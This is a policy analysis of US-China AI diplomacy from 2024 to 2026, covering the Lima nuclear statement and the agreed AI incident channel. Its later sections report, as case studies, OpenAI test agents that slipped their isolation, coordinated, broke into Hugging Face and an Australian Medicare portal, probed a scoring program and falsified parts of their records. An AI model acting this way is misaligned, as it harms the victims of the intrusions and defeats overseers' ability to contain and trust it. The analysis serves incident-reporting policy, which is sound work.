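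Sources disagree on whether the American delegation was more technical than the Chinese one. Singer says it was, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, but the Asia Society says that generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel on the American side too. The White House named only the two heads of its delegation and did not say whether the Commerce Department sent its model testers, its export-control officials or both. In any case, a government that regrets its choice of delegates can send different ones next time. Beijing may have decided to do this, since Quartz (2026) reports that by July 2026 it was seeking technical engagement instead of political talks.

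A week after Geneva, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore warned that Donald Trump might suspend the talks if he won the American election (RSIS (2024)). According to the Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of government. It attributes this mainly to the generalist staffing, but a dialogue can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it when a new president replaces the officials who run it.

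The change of administration explains the long gap after January 2025, as Trump waited almost 16 months before agreeing to new talks. It does not explain why there was no second round in autumn 2024. Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva and for nearly five after the promise in Beijing, which was enough time to arrange another one-day meeting.

Neither government appears to have given a public reason for the lack of a second round. The most likely explanation is that the dispute over chips made another round a low priority, so the two sides still had not set a date by the US election. After that, Chinese officials had an obvious reason to wait to see whom they would be dealing with.

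### The nuclear statement in Lima

Biden and Xi still agreed on something about AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the US election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had not said this before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting, so the dispute that had soured the Geneva talks did not rule out every agreement.

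The two governments' common ground was narrow. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two official texts together. Both contain the nuclear sentence and call for international cooperation and "AI for good". Only the American text adds that the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and that they wanted military AI developed prudently and responsibly.

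Before Geneva, the State Department had already pressed China and Russia to match the US declaration that only humans would decide on using nuclear weapons (DT Next's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). When a reporter in Lima asked why China had changed its position on this commitment, Sullivan said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). He called the agreement a basic principle to build on, and said he had no assurance that the next administration would do so.

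The statement was possible largely because neither president had to give up a plan. Sullivan did not think anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it.

It also required no disclosure, so neither side had to describe its command system, reveal how it used AI in early warning, or admit to a fault. The wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention software that detects a supposed attack or recommends a response, although an error in that software could mislead the human who decides. It also does not oblige either government to tell the other if such software fails.

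*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, called the Lima statement the most significant advance from talks whose results had otherwise been modest. Kimmel's later survey suggests why diplomats reached that agreement first. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China to rate twelve possible topics for talks on AI safety. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The group was small and drawn from Kimmel's own contacts.

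A government can break a declaration without the other government being able to prove it. Kimmel's example is the 2015 promise by both countries not to steal trade secrets through hacking to help their companies. In his account, it was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. The Lima statement also has no means of verification, so if China or the United States automated part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, the other might not find out.

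An agreement to exchange information has a different weakness, in that it fails as soon as one side declines to talk. When a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in February 2023, the two militaries already had a crisis telephone link. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

A government can keep the Lima promise without disclosing anything. A promise to report AI incidents would have been just as easy to announce, but after the first serious accident, one government would have had to admit to the other that something had gone wrong.

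## The 2026 agreement to set up an incident channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to tell each other when an AI system goes wrong. Biden and Xi had not attempted this in Lima. The agreement was part of a package that dealt mostly with trade. Each government's text on the new AI talks and the incident channel is three sentences long, and only one sentence concerns the channel.

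### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Guo described the subject only in general terms, as developing AI and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

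Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then spread them to the rest of the world. Beijing had little reason to accept such guardrails. It would give up less by joining a reporting channel, because a government can report an incident without adopting another country's rules for preventing one.

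The first session took place four months later, as part of a round of trade talks. On Sunday 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried in China Daily, has one sentence on AI, after its account of the trade discussions. The Chinese commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The public accounts do not record how long the officials spent on AI or whether any engineers attended. In Geneva, the delegations had spent seven hours on AI alone.

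Bessent concentrated on the incident channel that weekend, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides had already discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that reached the level of national security, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

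Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. His post did not concern incidents, and neither did Xi's remark at the White House that AI must always develop under human control, which was reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

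The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) at about 11.30 p.m. on the last day of the visit, and Beijing published its own text on the Saturday. On the Monday, the Chinese commerce ministry said the consensus on AI was one of the results of the 20 to 23 September trade round, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The trade negotiators had apparently settled the matter before the presidents met.

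### The American and Chinese texts

The table shows the White House's wording, as reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), beside the wording from China's State Council, as quoted by ChinaTechNews.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
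| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The texts are so alike that the negotiators probably agreed on the wording in advance and each side then inserted its own name for the technology. This was an improvement on the 2023 Woodside summit, after which the two governments did not publish a common purpose.

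China has confirmed the channel in its own statements. In addition to the State Council's text, the foreign ministry included the channel in an eight-point list of what the leaders had agreed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the commerce ministry repeated it two days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported it in English.

The two governments politely disagree about what to call the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". It did not say that Xi had adopted the term, and Chinese officials still write "AI". The difference has no practical effect at present, but it would matter if Washington later reserved "super intelligence" for the most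 advanced systems. American officials could then say that a failure in an ordinary booking agent was not an "SI incident", even if Chinese officials considered it an AI incident.

The Chinese commerce ministry and Xinhua use the phrase "AI-related incidents", which is broader still. A gang's use of a chatbot to write ransomware is related to AI, even if it might not be called an AI incident. The wording may only reflect a translator's choice, but a lawyer could use it to argue for or against reporting an incident.

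In its account of the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry also said that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries may therefore eventually have separate channels for AI incidents and military crises. Neither government has explained which one it would use to report a military accident caused by AI.

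### What had changed since Geneva

In 2024 Washington treated the talks mainly as a specialised discussion of AI risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. By September 2026 AI had become part of economic diplomacy, and Bessent and He had taken over from the diplomats and security officials who led the talks in Geneva.

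The move has some advantages because He is a vice-premier, and so outranks the ministers whose staff would know about a failure at a Chinese developer. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva, ran one department of the foreign ministry. But even a vice-premier cannot simply order the internet regulator to hand over a file, because it answers to a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs.

The trade talks also have deadlines. Bessent and He have to keep meeting because their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and they will keep discussing AI if it stays on their agenda. By contrast, the promised second round of the Geneva talks never happened, partly because neither government was in a hurry.

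A quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks. Chinese officials, who complained about export controls in Geneva, can now raise them with a cabinet member who publicly defends the new limits on remote access to chips. That makes it easier to strike a bargain but harder to keep safety out of the bargaining.

Neither the Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry tests frontier models, but the Treasury has some experience with the risks these models pose to other organizations' software. Bessent said in May that it was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired vulnerabilities, and would do the same with smaller banks. He expected Google and OpenAI to make jumps in ability like the one Anthropic made with Mythos. These concerns give him a practical reason to want early warning of an AI agent loose in a payment system, wherever it started.

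By the time Bessent and He met in New York, AI agents built with OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face. The break-in probably helps explain why the talks produced a channel for incidents instead of another general statement about risk. It cannot explain why the dialogue began, because the leaders had agreed to talk in May, two months before it happened.

Bessent's list of subjects fits this explanation. He said that future discussions could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Hugging Face break-in had made the danger of uncontrolled agents vivid, and the fear of terrorists and gangs gaining such capabilities dates back to at least May.

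### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York. He said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, describes the channel as a "direct" one for "serious" incidents. Neither word appears in the September texts. "Serious" matters more because it implies a threshold for notification, though nobody has said where that threshold lies.

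Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address AI safety risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. They agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The Chinese account, as relayed by 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Доналд Тръмп*, does not mention the incident channel. The omission is no evidence of progress, and only weak evidence of trouble, because such accounts are short and Beijing had already confirmed the channel. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared on 20 November.

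Public accounts do not make clear whether the AI session due by the end of November took place. The Korea Times thought that the "next exchange" in the White House text meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where Bessent sat beside Trump. If the two governments count that meeting, they met the deadline, but it lasted an hour and also covered tariffs, Taiwan and Iran, which cannot have left much time to discuss how a channel would work. However, the Chinese commerce ministry had described the dialogue as led by He and Bessent, which suggests a separate meeting.

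Back in Washington, Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that his tone changed as he faced growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He may have meant the incident channel, a new set of rules, or the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the same day.

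### The understanding on military AI

Bessent described that understanding in two ways in a CNBC interview, which The Straits Times reported. The broader version was that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises are quite different. If a warship's AI system shot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, that would break the broader promise but not the narrower one, because a single interception is not a major operation. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer approved the plan in advance.

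There is also less evidence for this understanding than for the channel. Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima and the sentence on incidents in September. For military AI, the main public evidence is Bessent's statement. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, but he was speaking of AI in general, and 24 Chasa's version of the Chinese account does not refer to military uses. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

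Even a precise version of the military promise about human involvement would not replace an incident channel, because, like the Lima statement, it requires no disclosure. A government could therefore keep that promise while breaking a promise to report incidents. Suppose an officer launched an American surveillance drone on a routine flight and its navigation software took it into Chinese airspace. The United States would have kept its promise about human involvement, since a person launched the drone and no major operation was under way, but Beijing would badly want a message saying that the flight was an error. An army that deliberately let software start an attack would have broken the military promise, and it could not be expected to report this through an incident channel.

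### What the public record leaves open

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, made the same point and added that the White House had given no starting date.

Officials have given two indications of which incidents count: Bessent's "serious" and the "national security level" of the talks before the summit. The altered bookings at Ningbo probably did not threaten China's national security. Whether they were serious depends on who decides, which no public text specifies. If the sender decides alone, a government could report nothing for years and still keep its promise by finding that nothing serious had happened. Staying silent would be harder if the receiver could ask about events it had noticed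 itself. Outside experts have proposed thresholds, and Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, advise keeping the scope of such exchanges narrow.

Neither government has named the office that will staff its end. Bessent and He can lead a dialogue, but other people will have to answer the calls. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, depending on the season, so office hours barely overlap, and an incident reported at three in the afternoon in one capital will reach the other in the middle of the night. The person on duty also needs to know whom to call next. A Treasury officer who receives a list of suspicious internet addresses at 2 a.m. must get it to people who can block them.

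Washington and Beijing have published one sentence each about the AI channel. Some commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline, but the memorandum that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963 gave far more detail. Its annex specified the teleprinters, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit. Each government also undertook to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The hotline opened ten weeks after the signing.

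The deadline for sending a message is also unclear. Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings, but neither text sets a limit in hours or specifies when the period begins. A limit of 24 hours from detection would suit a company with good monitoring, but it would also reward companies for monitoring less, because the period would never begin for an incident that nobody detects.

The most awkward omission is a rule on how the receiver may use a message. The Treasury administers American financial sanctions, and the Chinese commerce ministry administers China's export controls, so a report that names a company would go, at least at first, to departments that can punish that company. The two governments could promise not to use incident messages in sanctions or licensing cases, but neither has publicly done so.

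The two governments would also have to decide how widely the recipient may share a message. If the United States sends China the traces of a rogue agent, the Chinese authorities can protect Chinese banks only by giving them the traces, which hundreds of people would then see. Restricting the message to one ministry would keep the information more secure, but the banks couldn't use it to protect themselves.

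The available evidence suggests that the channel was not yet working by mid-November. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Board of Trade, which the same leaders created, gives a rough idea of the likely pace. They chartered it in May, and the White House announced in September that it had gone into operation, but according to Ng it first met on 13 November, by video, six months after it was chartered. At that pace the incident channel would open in late March 2027, but it needs more preparation than a video call, including duty officers and an agreed definition of an incident.

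The governments have opportunities to do that work before then. Guo said on 28 September that the AI talks were integral to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The action plan promised in Shenzhen covers that relationship, so the negotiators could write the channel's rules into it. Trump and Xi also expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If a serious incident happens before the channel opens, officials will have to rely on their embassies or on the contacts between Bessent's office and He's, which have so far dealt mostly with trade.

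## Two incidents of 2026 as tests of what could be told

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into computers at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide, and, in a separate incident, into computers belonging to the Australian government. Neither victim was Chinese, but the cases show what a message between governments could contain and how soon anyone could have sent it.

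### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, without any human telling them to, agents from the test broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its public service. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

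Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week". The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys), but Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It had already rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company could tell that the attacker was a system of autonomous AI agents, but not which model they used or who was running them.

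At first, OpenAI did not know about its own part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

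Identifying the attacker therefore took a week from the end of the attack, even though both companies were American and had been in contact since 17 July. Each held part of the evidence. If the victim had been a Chinese company, OpenAI's investigators would have had no obvious person to ask, and the identification could easily have taken a month. The decisive evidence was a few credentials and a server name, which reveal almost nothing about how a model works.

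People had begun to draw political lessons from the attack before they knew its cause. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse it with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, which were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Once OpenAI had come forward, Sherman (2026) drew a different lesson in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, arguing that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself against an American model.

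OpenAI's account also changed after 21 July. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI had also said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. A government that had passed the first version to Beijing would have had to correct it twice in five weeks.

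The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published 37 pages and METR published 91 with Redwood Research, another research group, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had established that the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The agents had also used accounts on four other services.

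### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened earlier but became known later. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

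Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November document the warning almost hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the breach at between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched back through billions of test and training runs, and by 12 August, 54 days after the Medicare breach, its security team had recorded it. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

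The total delay between the breach and the email was 83 days, or 84 if the breach is dated in American time and the email in Australian time. This discrepancy is a good reason to include a time zone in any notice.

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. On 15 September staff confirmed that the portal had a weakness and took it offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute first heard on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time, and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

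The email's contents were quite good. OpenAI described what the model had read and written on the server, listed the harms it had looked for and not found, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia could act on this without learning how OpenAI had built the model. But OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one, first checking that the weakness was real and then rating the incident low in impact. If OpenAI had opened by saying that its agent had broken into a government system, the news would probably have reached ministers sooner.

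Once ministers' staff knew, they worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. The agency's head of information security wanted the company to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Washington and Beijing would have the same worry about each other, so it would help them to agree in advance on who may announce an incident and when.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Albanese had already complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone. He also thought his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked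 for technical counterparts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both reasons are ordinary, even conscientious, and officials in Washington would have them too when deciding whether to write to Beijing.

Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It now monitored training in real time, and had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company had looked for similar cases in Australia, had found none, and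 would report any within days. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

Australia was told 83 days late, even though it is a close ally of the United States, OpenAI has staff there, and the message came directly from the company. A warning sent through the incident channel would have to pass from the company to Washington, then to Beijing, then to whoever ran the affected system, and it could sit unread at each stage. The process could not start unless the company told Washington, which is why Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major developers to report serious incidents.

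### A notice to Beijing about the July attack

If the incident channel had existed in July and both companies had told Washington everything as soon as they knew it, Washington would have had some reason to write to Beijing. Chinese developers also use Hugging Face, and the company was advising its users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let a program into an account. Triolo's proposed threshold, unauthorised access by an agent, would have required a notice, but Kyle Chan's higher threshold, serious harm, might not have.

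The table gives an invented draft for the evening of 20 July, the day before OpenAI went public.

| Field | Draft entry | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "11 to 13 July 2026, UTC." | Already public | Hugging Face had disclosed that the intrusion ran over a weekend. |
| Systems affected | "Part of Hugging Face's production systems. We are checking other services." | Already public, apart from the other services' names | Other victims may want to hear first and announce it themselves. Even in August, OpenAI called one of them only "Organization 1". |
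| Still under way? | "Not at Hugging Face. The developer is shutting down related activity on its own systems." | Harmless | It tells the receiver how urgent the matter is, and nothing about how the agents work. |
| Kind of model | "Agents under test at a US developer, some of them using an unreleased model." | Sensitive | A rival learns what an unreleased model can do. |
| Effects | "The agents took some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face has found no tampering with public files." | Already public | Hugging Face published this on 16 July. |
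| Cause | "The agents acted without instructions during a security test. We are still investigating." | Harmless as written; sensitive in more detail | More detail would expose weaknesses that engineers had not yet fixed. |
| Containment | "Hugging Face has rebuilt the affected machines. The developer has stopped the test." | Partly public, otherwise harmless | Stopping a test reveals no ability. |
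| Help requested | "Please ask Chinese users of Hugging Face to replace their access tokens, and tell us of any similar activity since 8 July." | Harmless | Hugging Face had given its users the same advice about tokens. |

The kind of model is the only detail that is sensitive even when stated briefly, and OpenAI published it the next day. An engineer at a Chinese company that used Hugging Face would first have wanted to know when the attack happened, what it reached, whether it was over and what to do. She could have replaced her tokens without knowing which model carried out the attack. The kind of model matters more to diplomats, who need to know whether they are dealing with an accident or a hostile act, but the phrase "agents under test" would have been enough for that.

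OpenAI set similar limits on disclosure when it reviewed METR's report. It had the right to remove any non-public information. It withheld some material as intellectual property, including some figures about the agents' records, and allowed METR to reproduce only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR could still publish the dates, the scale of the attack and the victim's name.

The next table shows what Washington could have entered on four dates.

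| Field | 13 July | 16 July | 20 July | Late August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Blank | Over the weekend | 11–13 July | Dated timeline from May to July |
| Systems affected | Hugging Face, if it had noticed | Several internal clusters at Hugging Face | Also OpenAI's research systems | Also accounts on four other services |
| Still under way? | Blank | Over at Hugging Face, unknown elsewhere | OpenAI is stopping it | Over |
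| Kind of model | Blank | Autonomous agents, model unknown | OpenAI models under test, one unreleased | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype |
| Effects | Blank | Some internal data and credentials taken | The same | Also four private code repositories |
| Cause | Blank | Unknown attacker | Uninstructed test agents, provisionally | Two detailed reports |
| Containment | Blank | Hugging Face has rebuilt its machines | OpenAI has also stopped the test | OpenAI has also locked the prototype away |
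| Help requested | Blank | "Do you recognise this activity?" | Replace tokens, report similar activity | Compare findings |

The 13 July column may slightly understate what could have been told, depending on which day that week Hugging Face spotted the intrusion. By 16 July the company could have supplied most of what another potential victim would need, although nobody yet knew who the attacker was. A rule that let governments wait for attribution would have delayed that information by four days in this case, and by nearly two months in the Medicare case, where the victim had noticed nothing.

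The "Still under way?" field needs to state where an incident has ended, because it can be over on one organisation's systems and continue on another's. On 16 July Hugging Face could truthfully report that it had removed the attacker from its systems. But agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own networks until 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The request for help on 16 July is the most delicate entry, because Beijing could easily have taken "Do you recognise this activity?" as an accusation. Chinese officials may also suspect the United States. In March a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI-powered reconnaissance of China's power grids. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s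 Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). If the July agents had attacked a Chinese cloud company, officials who shared her view would have had a week to suspect the Pentagon. By 20 July, Washington would have wanted Beijing to know that a test had gone wrong, even though that was embarrassing.

### How Chinese media and experts responded

OpenAI and METR also issued their August reports in Chinese, so Chinese officials could eventually read far more than any notice would have contained. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* describes a mixed response. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, covered the reports in neutral, technical language. It also interviewed Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. He advised treating every AI agent as a potential insider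 threat and restricting what it may do.

Other state outlets gave a more patriotic account. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese model. Xinhua wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day", which went further than the evidence supports. A Hugging Face employee did tell CNBC that the model had helped to contain the attack quickly, but the company's July notice describes using it to analyse the logs, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time.

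American officials should expect similar headlines if they admit a failure to Beijing and the admission leaks. In this case, though, the Chinese outlets relied entirely on information the companies had published.

The most useful Chinese suggestion came from Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360. He wanted disclosures of AI incidents to separate confirmed fact, speculation and claims that still lack evidence. A notice could do this with an extra column that marks each entry "confirmed", "suspected" or "unknown". The US government could then have marked the agents' motive "suspected" in July and revised it in August without appearing to have misled anyone.

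### A failure with no outside victim

The same form works badly for a failure that stays inside a laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal software server, and they took the server offline. The leaders of that response did not know how much the messages between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

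A form filled in on 5 July would have had to name OpenAI's own research network as the affected system, which would help a spy. The entry for the kind of model would disclose an unreleased one, the effects would show how far it could get, and the cause and containment measures would show which defences had failed. If the incident was still under way, an intruder would learn that it was a good day to try. Only the time would be fairly harmless to share, and there would be nothing to ask of Beijing. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had published half of what the form asks for before OpenAI knew that it was involved. In this case there was no victim to publish anything, and no Chinese engineer needed to replace a token that night.

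The information would still have been valuable, because other developers running similar tests could have checked their own networks. OpenAI shared part of it on 6 July, when it told JFrog, the company that makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had used. JFrog could then fix the flaw for its other customers, wherever they were, without telling them about OpenAI's agents. But other laboratories would not have learned from a software fix that agents under test had begun to cooperate and look for ways out.

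Governments could share that kind of warning in aggregate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents did something their users had not wanted, such as escaping from a test or inventing results. An annual count of such incidents by type, without the names of developers or models, would reveal much less than a report on any one of them.

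METR wants to go much further, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst incidents and able to run the models and analyse the training data. OpenAI allowed three researchers onto its premises for six days and gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning. It would be very unlikely to offer a Chinese official the same access. An official who did receive such records could not take them at face value, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

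## What each government learns from its own developers

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can warn the other about an incident that its own companies have not reported to it. China requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the duty mostly falls on the organisation whose network is affected, which may know nothing about the AI system that caused the incident. Three American states have created reporting duties specifically for frontier developers, but those duties cover few events, and the reports go to state offices instead of the federal government.

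### China's rules on cyber incidents

The Cyberspace Administration issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). They apply to every "network operator" in China, Chinese or foreign, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. That includes a company with a public chatbot as well as a port or a hospital.

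The measures do not mention AI, but they are broad enough to cover some AI incidents. The Cyberspace Administration's questions and answers define an incident as an event that damages a network, an information system or its data and has adverse effects on the state, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, human error, faulty software or a natural disaster. A hospital with a serious computer failure therefore has to report it even if no one yet knows whether an AI agent was responsible.

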